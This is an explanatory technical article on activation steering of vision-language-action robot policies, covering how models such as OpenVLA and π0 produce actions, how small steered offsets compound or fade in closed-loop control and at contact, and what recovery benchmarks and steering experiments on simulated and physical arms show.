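# Activation steering of vision-language-action robot policies in closed-loop physical control

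## What does it mean to steer a robot policy from the inside?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot. Roboticists call a program that chooses commands from observations a policy, and one complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on a physical robot, a rollout. Activation steering changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and command, while the robot is running, without changing the trained weights. Researchers have used it to make a robot arm move more slowly, lift an object higher or grasp it in a different place.

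A robot arm at a table might have to pick up a mug and set it on a plate. Many times during the task, the model controlling the arm receives a new image and produces the hand's next few movements.

### How the model computes a command

The inputs first become tokens, which are vectors of equal length arranged in a sequence. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a typical pipeline in an open model with 7 billion parameters. Two vision encoders convert patches of a 224-by-224-pixel image into vectors. A small network called a projector then maps these vectors into the input space of the language model Llama 2, where they are combined with the words of the instruction. Other models also take several camera views and the robot's joint angles.

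A stack of transformer layers then processes the sequence. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens (for instance, from the image patches that show the mug to the word "mug"), and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. An activation is the vector a layer computes for one input. The backbone of π0, a model that recurs in the steering literature, has 18 layers, and its activations have 2,048 numbers each. Because layers add to the stream and do not replace it, a vector that an experimenter inserts at a middle layer is still present for later layers.

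VLA models differ in how they turn the output of their last layers into motion. OpenVLA emits action tokens one after another, much as a language model emits words. For a single arm, each command has seven numbers: three for displacement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model picks each number from 256 bins, which divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. If that range were 5 cm for vertical motion, a bin would cover about 0.2 mm. A small internal change therefore either leaves the chosen bin the same or switches it to another. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with close copies from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active units. Task success fell to zero at every layer except the last, which they attribute to small errors that led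 to wrong bins.

Using one token for every number at every instant becomes unwieldy on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz et al., 2025) compresses a second of motion at a time with the discrete cosine transform, the method behind JPEG images, which describes a curve as a sum of slow and fast waves. This cut a second of two-armed shirt folding from 700 tokens to 53 on average. The paper's model, π0-FAST, outputs the slow waves first, so its early tokens set the overall shape of the movement, and changing one of them would alter the motion throughout that second.

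Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, dropped action tokens of this kind altogether. They joined a backbone of 3 billion parameters to a separate action expert of 300 million, which starts from random numbers in the shape of 50 future commands and refines all 50 together in ten steps:

A ← A + 0.1 · F(A, o)

Here A is the block of commands, o is the observation (images, instruction and joint angles) and F is the expert's output, a direction in which to shift the block. Flow matching trains F so that ten such shifts turn noise into a plausible movement. The expert uses the backbone's activations through attention, but the backbone runs only once per block, so an edit there gives all ten steps the same altered activations. An edit inside the expert is applied at each step, and its effect carries into the next step through the shifted block. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering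 (COAST)* (2026) edits the expert.

Several later models keep the scheme. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) adds a written subtask before the action expert. Given "put away the dishes", the model might first write "pick up the plate", and the motion then depends on the observation and that text, not directly on the original instruction. The GR00T models replace the expert with a diffusion transformer. *FLARE* (2025), which follows the GR00T N1 design, alternates between attention among the action tokens and attention to the vision-language output, and takes four refinement steps. *π*0.6* (2025) reports using flow matching again, with an 860-million-parameter expert.

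### Action chunks and test beds

An action chunk is the block of commands that a model computes at once, and the robot executes part or all of it before the model runs again. In the π0 experiments, arms that took 20 commands a second executed 16 of the 50 commands in each chunk, taking 0.8 seconds. Robots that took 50 commands a second executed 25, taking 0.5 seconds. Black and colleagues ran these commands open-loop, meaning that the robot finished them before a new image could affect its motion. If the fingers knock the mug 0.1 seconds into a chunk, the arm continues on its old course for another 0.7 or 0.4 seconds, respectively.

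Pertsch and colleagues note that action chunks make motion more consistent over time and reduce the compounding of errors. Chunks also help because large models take time to run. On a consumer graphics card, π0 needs about 100 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk, and π0-FAST needs roughly 750. When a policy acts in chunks, a single steering edit commits the arm to a whole stretch of altered motion. The rollout is still a closed loop, because each executed chunk changes the scene that the model receives as its next input.

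Three of the four usual test beds are simulators. As used by Grant and colleagues, LIBERO has 40 manipulation tasks in four suites, MetaWorld has 50 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and SimplerEnv has 10 tasks on two robot bodies. The fourth, DROID, is a standard physical robot set-up with a large dataset of tabletop manipulation, recorded at 15 commands a second. Fine-tuned policies succeed in over 90% of LIBERO rollouts, but these scores warrant some caution because, in tests that Grant and colleagues cite, slight shifts of the objects reduced OpenVLA and π0 to 0% success on every task.

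### What steering changes, and what it leaves alone

The general formula is short:

h′ = h + αv

The vector h is an activation at some layer, v is a direction in the same space, α is a number that sets the strength, and the rest of the network receives h′ in place of h. The method came from research on language models. In 2023, Turner and colleagues used "activation addition" to alter a model's text by adding vectors to its activations, and Li and colleagues used a related intervention to draw more truthful answers from a language model.

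Methods differ mostly in where v comes from. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) uses value vectors, the fixed directions that single feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear observer, which is a map that reads a quantity such as height from the activations, and steers along the direction the observer reads. Two other interventions fit the same formula if v can depend on h. Activation replay overwrites h with a recorded activation, so v is the recording minus h, and α is 1. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* multiplies the activation by a matrix C, which gives h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh, so v is Ch − h, and α is β.

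The strength α has no physical unit, so α = 2 does not correspond to a fixed number of centimetres of lift. The same value may also have different effects at different layers. Buurmeijer and colleagues found weaker responses when they edited later layers, and they suspect that activations there are larger, so a fixed addition has less effect.

Prompting and fine-tuning also change a robot's behaviour, but they act at different places from steering. Prompting changes the instruction, so the network computes its activations from the new words. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the change lasts until someone trains the model again. The effects of fine-tuning and steering can be hard to separate in practice. Before Häon and colleagues steered a physical arm, they fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in height and speed, without labels for the variation. Their steering left the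 weights unchanged, but it drew on behaviour that the fine-tuning data had supplied.

Another way to control a robot is to sample several actions from its policy and choose one, which leaves the network's computation unchanged. Buurmeijer and colleagues tried this on LIBERO tasks that required lifting the object either below 10 cm or above 20 cm during transport. Even with 100 candidate action chunks at each step, fewer than 10% of rollouts met either limit, presumably because the policy seldom generated a movement that did. Sampling 100 candidates also raised median computing time by 583%, compared with about 1% for steering.

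Clipping changes the command after the network has produced it. It did well on the same height limits, and for a simple geometric rule there seems to be little reason to steer inside the network instead. Clipping is less suited to a rule such as "take the mug by its handle", because no single coordinate of the command separates handle from rim.

The method in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) is a borderline case of steering from the inside. It feeds a user's input into the action tokens, and the pretrained policy continues from there. Like activation steering, it needs no training, but it acts on the model's output tokens and changes the hidden activations only indirectly.

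### From activation to object

To make a robot put a mug on a plate, an edit has to change the activation, then the command the policy outputs, then the path the arm executes, and finally the state of the mug. An experiment can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

The controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues computes the smallest addition that brings the observer's reading inside a chosen interval. They state that this guarantee covers only the reading, not the commands that follow. To measure the effect on commands, they added observer directions at varying strengths α to one layer of π0 or π0-FAST and compared the proposed actions over 50 LIBERO episodes, without executing them. The average vertical command changed monotonically with α. The gripper command, which decides when the fingers close, responded less regularly. The trend in the average is also weak evidence about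 any single command, such as the one issued when the hand reaches the mug.

The controller was then tested on DROID hardware with a mug full of coffee. The gripper took the handle in 74% of 50 rollouts, up from 14% without steering. In the other 13, a finger still went into the coffee, even though the same guarantee on the reading applied.

Steering a policy's commands is also different from steering the arm's path. In a speed test on a UR5 arm, Häon and colleagues computed the commands of every steered variant side by side but executed only those of the unsteered model. The "slow" variant's commands specified the smallest movements. But each command was based on an image from an arm moving at its normal speed, and a slower arm would have produced different images from the first chunk onwards. The result therefore applies only to the commands, since the arm never followed a slow path. Even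 when steered commands are executed, clipping limits how far the arm can rise in one control step, so Buurmeijer and colleagues had to begin the correction with a 4 cm margin to get the object above 20 cm in time.

An intervention may reproduce the intended path and still leave the object in the wrong place. Grant and colleagues moved a target block 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, then replayed the recorded activations in a policy that controlled a UR10e arm. The arm went to the recorded position in all 50 rollouts, so the intervention worked every time if judged by path alone. But the gripper closed on empty air, or on a different block if one was there.

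A single correct choice by the robot can be weak evidence that steering caused it. In one of the hardware tests by Buurmeijer and colleagues, the robot had to choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender, and the unsteered policy already chose the banana in 52% of rollouts. They also counted handling the chosen object as success and did not test whether the robot completed the blender task. Whether steering changed the intended quantity and whether the robot finished its task need to be measured separately. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats the tension between the two as a design problem and adjusts the strength of the edit during the run.

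### A steered sentence and a steered arm

Language models and robot policies both work on the results of their own earlier output, but a robot's mistakes are harder to undo. If steering spoils a sentence, a user can delete it and start again from the same prompt. A robot arm has mass, so it keeps moving for a moment after its command changes. A difference of a few millimetres at contact can decide whether the fingers close around a mug's handle or push the mug away, and a mug on its side stays there until something sets it upright. Buurmeijer and colleagues' definitions therefore don't require a feature to be controllable at every time step, since later edits cannot undo a choice that the robot has already carried out.

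A state is recoverable if the policy can still complete the task from it, as it may after a mug has slid 2 cm. Which states are recoverable depends partly on training. Black and colleagues mixed high-quality demonstrations with more varied, lower-quality data because clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, and so few examples of how to recover from one. Steering can lead to situations that neither kind of data covers, and the trained policy must then produce the next command from there.

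## How does a small change in motion become a different physical outcome?

A steered command moves the hand slightly off the path it would otherwise have taken, and the next camera image shows the hand in its new position. The policy may then reduce the offset, leave it unchanged or add to it. A short calculation shows how far the offset can grow while the hand moves through free air, but it no longer applies once the fingers touch something.

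### A constant push through free air

Let x(t) be the physical state at step t, meaning the positions of the arm and the objects, and let a(t) be the command. The physics of the arm and the table, written f, determine the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t))

Without steering, the command is a(t) = q(x(t)), where q is the policy. Suppose that steering adds the same small amount s to every command. This is a simplification, since the same edit can change the command by different amounts in different scenes. Let d(t) be the gap between the steered and the unsteered rollout. Subtracting one rollout from the other gives

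d(t+1) = f(x + d, q(x + d) + s) − f(x, q(x))

where x and d on the right-hand side are the values at step t. Over a short enough distance, f and q are nearly straight lines, so for small d and s the equation reduces to

d(t+1) = r d(t) + b, with r = p + gk and b = gs

For a single direction of motion, p is the share of an offset that would remain if the policy did not react to it, g is the distance the hand moves per unit of command, and k is the change in the policy's command per millimetre of offset. The factor r therefore combines the environment's response with the policy's.

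An arm that receives displacement commands stays where the last one left it, so p = 1. If it also follows its commands exactly, g = 1. A policy that corrects a tenth of the offset at each step has k = −0.1, which gives r = 0.9. A policy that does not react to the offset has r = 1. If the new image leads the policy to increase the offset by 5% at each step, r = 1.05.

Starting from no offset, the gap after T steps is

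d(T) = b(1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1))

Take a push of b = 1 mm per step for 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 20 commands a second, and an open gripper with 10 mm of clearance on each side of a mug:

| r | Offset after 10 steps | Offset after 50 steps | Exceeds 10 mm of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | about 10 mm (9.95) | never |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | at step 11 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 mm | about 209 mm | at step 9 |

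These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a robot, but they show that the final offset can be a poor guide to whether the grasp succeeds. With r = 1 and r = 1.05, the hand ends up in very different places but runs out of clearance at times no more than two steps apart. For this grasp, whether the policy corrects the offset at all matters more than how fast an uncorrected offset grows.

After the steering is switched off, the offset halves in about seven steps if r = 0.9 and stays the same if r = 1. If r = 1.05, it keeps growing, doubling every 14 steps.

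On a real arm, r is a matrix, because an offset in one direction can affect motion in another. The policy might correct a sideways offset but ignore a vertical one. The matrix also changes during the task. A policy may well react more strongly to a 1 cm offset when the hand is beside the mug than when it is in mid-air, where there is less in the image to compare the hand with.

### Results on compounding errors

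Whether an offset shrinks or grows depends on how the policy reacts to states it seldom saw in training. VLA models learn largely by imitating demonstrations, and theorists have studied how the errors of such policies build up. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

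J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the total cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and if it cannot recover, it may incur a cost at every remaining step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes the quadratic growth to an inability to recover.

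The bound is tight, meaning some problems do show this growth. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula. With a 1% error rate over 50 steps, the formula gives 9.4 expected mistakes if the predictor continues from its own outputs. If someone corrected each output before the next prediction, the expected number would be 0.5.

J grows linearly with the number of steps T only when mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues prove that J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to J if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u stays small if the expert can return to familiar states within a few steps. If one wrong action can break the mug, u may be as large as the number of steps left.

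These results fit a choice among a few discrete moves better than they fit continuous motion. A policy that moves the hand 12.01 mm where the expert moved it 12.00 mm has chosen a different action. It will do so at almost every step, so ε is 1 and the bound becomes useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measure errors by their size. They call a system stable if the gap between any two rollouts obeys

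gap(t+1) ≤ Cρ^t · gap(1) + Σ Cρ^(t−k) · |difference in input at step k|

for some C ≥ 1 and some ρ below 1, with the sum running over all steps k up to t. The effect of each push then fades by a factor ρ per step, and a constant push b can never open a gap wider than Cb/(1 − ρ). With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and b = 1 mm, the limit is 10 mm, as in the first row of the table.

An imitation policy's errors can compound even when the system it controls is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. For any learning method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, the execution error on at least one of these problems grows like 1.05^H over H steps, up to a ceiling, while the error on states the expert visits can stay small. That factor is 11.5 at H = 50 and about 17,000 at H = 200.

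The proof uses two versions of the physics that produce identical demonstrations, because the expert never deviates in the direction where they differ. A correction that works in one version increases the error in the other, and the learner has no data to distinguish them. If the system may be unstable without the expert's control, the factor rises to 2^H for every kind of policy.

In their simulations, the error of a policy trained by plain imitation fell on validation data as training went on, but rose in rollouts. Someone who checked only the policy's proposed commands offline would have concluded that it was improving.

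The same work also finds that simple imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert's control is stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The demonstrations then include examples of how to correct an offset in each direction.

None of this predicts what steering will do to a particular arm. Ross and Bagnell's bound is an upper limit, and steering deliberately makes the policy depart from the expert at almost every step, so ε is again close to 1. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds come from specially constructed problems, where the errors come from incomplete learning. A deliberate push also keeps the same direction at each step. With r = 1, 50 independent random errors of 1 mm typically add up to about 7 mm, whereas 50 pushes of 1 mm add up to 50 mm. Departing from the expert is also not a problem in itself if the user wanted the hand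 to travel higher.

The stability inequality still applies, because it holds for any added input, deliberate or accidental. To use it, an engineer would need C and ρ for the specific arm and policy. The result on spread-out data also suggests, but does not prove, that a push is safer in directions where the demonstrations varied.

### What changes at contact

In the linear calculation, halving the push halves the offset. Contact breaks this proportionality because the mug's position does not depend on the hand until a finger touches it. After that, the mug moves with the finger, so no single value of r describes both stages.

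Suppose one policy has r = 0.90 and another has r = 0.91. After 50 pushes of 1 mm, their offsets are 9.9 mm and 11.0 mm, so the two paths are about 1 mm apart at contact. In the first rollout, the fingers just pass on either side of the mug, then close and hold it. In the second, a fingertip hits the mug's wall and keeps moving, which knocks the mug over.

Whether a pushed mug slides or tips over depends on the height of the contact. A slow horizontal push tips the mug if it acts higher than w/μ above the table, where w is the distance from the centre of the base to its edge and μ is the coefficient of friction between mug and table. For a base 8 cm across and μ = 0.5, the limit is 8 cm. A steering edit that raises the robot's fingertip from 7.5 cm to 8.5 cm could therefore tip over a mug that would otherwise have slid harmlessly.

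A faster lift can cross a similar threshold. A 300-gram mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. If two fingers each press on it with 3 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, they can supply up to 3 newtons of friction, which is enough to hold the mug during a slow lift. A lift that accelerates at 1 m/s² needs about 3.2 newtons, so the mug slips.

Parts can also jam. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes such failures on a physical robot whose policy was not a VLA model. In one task, the robot had to slide its fingers under a book on a shelf and stand the book up. The fingers typically went in too high and missed the gap, or withdrew before the book stood steadily. In another, the robot had to thread a thin belt over two pulleys, and the belt caught on the base beside the small pulley. The belt does not stretch, so the tolerance for position errors shrank as the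 robot approached the second pulley.

When a robot touches a rigid surface, an error in its commanded position produces a force. Xu and colleagues report that pure position control always failed immediately on the book task because it triggered large forces. They ran every policy through a controller that yields like a spring, with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre. At that stiffness, if the commanded position is 10 mm inside a solid shelf, the arm presses on the shelf with about 10 newtons, and a stiffer arm would press harder.

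### Recoverable states and late corrections

If a mug falls over, a robot might still finish the task by setting it upright or picking it up from its side. Steering affects the task irreversibly when it moves the rollout from a recoverable state to one from which the policy can no longer finish.

Benchmarks define recoverable states more broadly. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a state as recoverable if some policy could still reach the goal from it. A smashed mug is unrecoverable by this definition, but a fallen mug is usually recoverable, even if the policy in control has never picked up a mug from its side.

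Liu and colleagues also show how the chance of recovery can disappear during a rollout. They took a failed attempt by a GR00T model to stack two bowls, saved the simulator's state every 20 control steps, and ran the task again from each saved state. The model could still complete the task from the two states before the failure, but it failed from every later one. This is a single example, but the method would suit steering experiments well because it shows when the model could no longer complete the task, as well as whether it failed.

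Action chunks make a correction more likely to come too late, because the push accumulates until the next chunk begins. If, in the earlier example with r = 0.9, a chunk of n commands removes as much of the offset visible at its start as n single commands would, the offset at the end of each chunk settles at n/(1 − 0.9^n) millimetres. This is 10 mm for single commands, about 12 mm for chunks of 4, 20 mm for chunks of 16 and 33 mm for chunks of 32. Only single commands keep the hand within the 10 mm clearance, even though the policy corrects just as strongly in each case.

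Simulated robots show the same tendency. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of commands executed per chunk from 4 (0.2 seconds of motion) to 32 (1.6 seconds), recovery rates fell in all four LIBERO suites.

Simchowitz and colleagues found the opposite in simulations, where executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions reduced the growth of errors. The two findings are compatible because the effect depends on whether offsets fade by themselves. They do in the simulated system, so a policy that reacts less often has fewer chances to make a wrong correction. But a mug that a robot has pushed aside stays there until something moves it back, so reacting less often only delays the correction.

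### How often policies recover

Two simulation benchmarks from September 2026 measure recovery directly. Both start a policy from the kind of state a steered rollout might reach, although neither involves steering.

To build LIBERO-Recover, Liu and colleagues ran six models on 130 LIBERO tasks and collected 2,178 states in which something had gone wrong. They then tested six models from these states, ten times each. They shifted the objects by up to 2 cm at the start of each trial and allowed 520 control steps, or 26 seconds. The table gives the range of recovery rates across the four task suites for their version of π0 at each of four difficulty levels.

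| Level | What the robot must do to recover | Recovery rate of π0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the failed action | 39–56% |
| 2 | Change the grasp or the approach | 11–42% |
| 3 | First restore the object, such as a displaced bowl | 6–25% |
| 4 | First restore or clear something else in the scene | 0–8% |

The decline is not perfectly regular, since π0 did slightly better at level 3 than at level 2 in one suite. But every model did much worse from disrupted starts than from normal ones. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, completed 94.5% to 98.4% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts, depending on the suite, but recovered in 15.6% to 32.6% of trials with disrupted starts.

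Two details of the design may affect the rates. Half of the trials began with the gripper fully closed, an abnormal start that adds its own difficulty. The researchers also trained all six models in a common framework, and their version of π0 has a different backbone from the original.

In one video of these failures, the robot failed to grasp a black bowl, then carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. Liu and colleagues report this case but do not measure how often it happens. A record of the gripper's height would look the same with or without the bowl, so an experiment that steers a robot to lift higher could count an empty lift as a success.

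In two other cases, an orange-juice container and a moka pot had fallen onto their sides, and the robot kept approaching them as if they were upright. In another, the robot reached for a wine bottle even though a bowl was in the way, and it struck the bowl, which made the scene harder to repair.

Liu and colleagues added 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery to the training data, which helped only a little. The average recovery rate of GR00T N1.5 rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, and its success on ordinary LIBERO tasks barely changed, from 86.5% to 87.2%.

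In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 scenarios, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. They kept 200 from each half for testing. To recreate a disrupted state, they replayed the commands that had led to it, then let the policy under test take over.

On LIBERO, all six policies did much worse from these states than from ordinary starts. π0.5 fell from 94.2% to 64.4% (95% confidence interval 59.2% to 69.5%), and π0 from 85.2% to 37.8%. UnifoLM, a VLA model from the robot maker Unitree, scored highest from ordinary starts, at 98.8%, but recovered in only 48.0% of trials. On RoboTwin, π0.5 fell only slightly, from 34.5% to 32.6%.

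The researchers created 127 of the 200 LIBERO test scenarios by adding a random number to each of the three displacement values in every command during the first 150 steps of a rollout. π0.5 later recovered from 65.0% of the resulting states and π0 from 32.6%. This procedure somewhat resembles steering, but unlike a steering push, the noise had no preferred direction, and it stopped before the researchers measured recovery.

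These percentages do not show how often robots recover in general. Li and colleagues excluded irreversible damage, so the data do not cover cases such as a steered robot breaking a mug. They also kept only states from which four reference policies together succeeded in 10% to 90% of 20 trials.

Whether a disrupted state is recoverable also depends heavily on the policy. On RoboTwin, four policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the disrupted states from their own failed rollouts. The best other policy recovered from the same states in 58% to 70% of trials, so many of them were still recoverable. Selection explains part of this gap, since every state came from a rollout that the original policy had failed.

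Li and colleagues raised π0.5's recovery rate from 64.4% to 74.0% by starting it 30 steps before the chosen state. A simulator can restore an earlier state exactly, but a physical robot would have to move the objects back. The recovery rate reached 71.2% without rewinding when a separate controller, trained on other policies' successful recoveries, took over for 30 steps and then returned control to π0.5.

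Some of the difficult states were sensitive to small differences in the replay, so Li and colleagues accepted a replay only if the hand and objects ended within 2 mm of their original positions.

### When a push leaves no trace

Feedback can also cancel most of the offset that would build up from a repeated push. A policy that corrects half of any offset at each step has r = 0.5, so a push of 1 mm per step never moves the hand more than 2 mm from its path. An offline measurement would show every command shifted by 1 mm, and someone who added up those shifts would predict a 50 mm offset after 50 steps.

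Contact can also erase differences. When two fingers close on a mug that is slightly off-centre, the nearer finger touches it first and slides it towards the middle. If the mug slides freely, approaches that were 5 mm apart can end in nearly the same grasp. The same 5 mm would matter a lot if it made a finger land on the rim.

The way RoboRecover was built gives some evidence that policies do correct deviations by themselves. When annotators found a deviation in a policy's rollout but later actions brought the task back on course, they discarded it as temporary. Li and colleagues do not report how many deviations were discarded, so readers cannot tell from the benchmark how common such corrections are. Discarding them also means that the reported recovery rates leave out many of the easiest cases.

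Raising the steering strength when no effect is visible can be risky. With r = 0.9, lifting the hand by 50 mm takes a push of about 5 mm per step, because the policy keeps pulling the hand back down. If the policy stops correcting, perhaps because the hand has left the region covered by its training data, the same push moves the hand another 5 mm at every step. In one experiment, strong steering ended with the arm colliding with a microwave.

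A rollout that shows no effect from steering is hard to interpret on its own. The edit may not have changed the commands, or it may have changed them and the policy then corrected the motion in response to new images. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by comparing the commands that the steered and unsteered models propose for the same images, then checking the path the arm followed.

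## Can internal features change how fast or how high a robot moves?

Some neurons in a VLA model are linked to words such as "slow" or "high". Häon and colleagues forced groups of these neurons to stay active and measured how the robot's motion changed. They describe their method as the first framework for steering VLA models by changing their internal activations. It finds steering directions in the trained weights, so it needs no extra data, which is useful because robot demonstrations are expensive to collect.

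### From neurons to words

The output of a feed-forward step is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

Here x is the vector that enters the step, fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is that neuron's value vector. Only the activations change with the images and the instruction. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors.

A value vector has as many entries as the vector from which the model computes its next token, so Häon and colleagues could multiply it by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as the neuron's label. For one OpenVLA neuron, the top five are all versions of "up" that differ in details such as capitalization. Another neuron's top tokens include both "up" and an action token, which is possible because OpenVLA's words and action tokens share a vocabulary.

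π0 seems to keep many of these word meanings even though it was trained to output only actions. Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors per layer from π0 and from PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is built. They looked for a common pattern among at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens and found such patterns at similar rates in both models. They estimated that training on robot data had repurposed less than a quarter of the neurons to predict actions.

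They then grouped neurons by meaning, either by hand or automatically. The automatic method averages the embeddings of each neuron's top five tokens, clusters neurons with similar averages, and picks the cluster closest to a word such as "up".

To steer the model, they replaced the activation of every neuron in the chosen group with the same constant α. This shifts the output of the feed-forward step by

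Δ = Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ

where the sum runs over the neurons in the group. With α = 10, a neuron whose activation would have been 1 adds nine extra units of its value vector, and a neuron already at 10 adds nothing. This is static steering, because α stays the same whether the hand is in mid-air or about to close on a mug.

### Fast and slow in simulation

The simulated tests used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten multi-stage tasks. Häon and colleagues selected "fast" and "slow" groups of 10 or 20 neurons by hand and tried strengths of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20. They ran each configuration ten times on every task.

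On average, the hand moved 27.73% further with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones, and the largest difference was 148.54%. The effect size (the difference between two conditions divided by the typical spread of the data) ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, which is large. The negative value presumably means that "slow" neurons produced slightly more movement than "fast" ones in at least one configuration.

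Häon and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all ten of their matched comparisons. With 100 rollouts per configuration, an effect as small as −0.091 would not normally reach that level, so the tests probably counted every control step as a separate observation. Because steps within a rollout are correlated, counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The 27.73% figure also compares the "fast" neurons only with the "slow" ones, so it is unclear whether the fast neurons sped the arm up or the slow ones held it back. More movement per step is not always useful, since a hand that jerks back and forth above the table covers more distance per step than one that moves steadily towards a mug.

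Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many steered rollouts completed the task. This omission matters most for the highest steering strength, because *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* repeated this kind of steering with OpenVLA, which failed most of its LIBERO rollouts at α = 20.

Häon and colleagues also tested which layers matter by selecting "up" neurons from the first half of the network, the second half or all layers. They again used six strengths, but with three group sizes. The average displacement was 0.098 with neurons from all layers, 0.086 with those from the second half and 0.007 with those from the first half. The difference between the second half and all layers was negligible (effect size −0.062). They call the displacement "Y-displacement", but the vertical axis in simulators like LIBERO is usually Z, so it is unclear whether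 these numbers measure height.

Early neurons may have had less effect because many later layers process what they add. Their labels may also be less reliable because they come from the output matrix, which the model applies only after the last layer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each condition used different neurons. Buurmeijer and colleagues saw weaker responses at later layers, but their directions came from measurements of the robot's state and actions, not from words.

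### Low and high on a real arm

For the physical tests, Häon and colleagues used π0-FAST on a UR5, a six-joint arm. The pretrained model could not do the tasks on their set-up, so they fine-tuned a separate copy for each of the two tasks on a small dataset. In the first task, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, with 25 demonstrations each at low, medium and high transport heights. In the second, it put a toy seal on a blue or white plate at one of three speeds, with 20 demonstrations for each combination of plate and speed. The instructions named the plate but never the height or speed.

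Steering could therefore be selecting one of the demonstrated movements, so the experiment is weak evidence that steering can produce new ones. The result is still informative about the labels, because the fine-tuning data never paired the word "low" with a low path.

In each steered condition, Häon and colleagues took six neurons that had relevant keywords among their top ten tokens and set them to α = 10. For comparison, they ran the model unsteered, with a changed prompt ("low place penguin in basket"), and with six random neurons set to the same value. They ran ten rollouts per condition.

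"Low" steering gave the lowest peak hand height, while "high" steering and random neurons made little difference compared with the unsteered model. The speed test showed the same pattern, with "slow" neurons producing the smallest commanded movements and "fast" neurons producing movements similar to the unsteered model's.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* criticises maximum height as a measure because the hand may start near its highest point. That probably does not explain the results here. Every rollout started from almost the same pose, so if the starting height had been the maximum, "low" steering could not have reduced it.

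Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" had little effect because the model may already treat its normal motion as high and fast. It may also be easier to reduce movement by accident than to increase it. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with close approximations, and the failed rollouts typically ended with the policy issuing near-zero commands. The random neurons partly test this explanation, since they should also have reduced movement if any disruption does. But Häon and colleagues drew only one random group and used it throughout the evaluation.

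Changing the prompt had less effect than steering, but this comparison may be somewhat unfair to prompting, because the model was fine-tuned on only a few fixed sentences and "low place penguin in basket" is an odd instruction. A clearer request might have worked better.

### Commands that the arm never carried out

The arm executed steered commands only in the height test. In the speed test, the unsteered model controlled the arm, and the effect of steering was measured offline. The paper presents both tests in the same way, with box plots of ten rollouts per condition.

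The main advantage of measuring offline is that every model receives identical images, so any difference between the commands comes from the edit. Measuring offline also avoids running an untested edit on a real arm. In the height test, the steered and unsteered models receive different images once their paths separate, which makes the cause of a later difference harder to trace. But the result includes the policy's response to its own altered motion, which would also occur in normal use.

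Suppose the hand has to carry the seal 400 mm, and the unsteered model commands 10 mm per step while the "slow" model proposes 8 mm. The unsteered arm arrives after 40 steps, by which point the "slow" proposals add up to only 320 mm. Häon and colleagues' appendix has a plot of this kind, showing lower cumulative displacement over one trajectory with "slow" steering.

At 8 mm per step, the slow arm would need 50 steps to cover the full 400 mm and deliver the seal. The offline test cannot show whether the policy would keep moving at that pace. After 40 steps, the arm would be 80 mm short of the plate, and the policy's next command would depend on an image that the experiment never produced.

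A steered arm might even stop. In Jin and colleagues' failed OpenVLA rollouts, a near-zero command left the scene unchanged, and the unchanged image led to another near-zero command. An offline test would miss such a stall because its images come from an unsteered arm that keeps moving.

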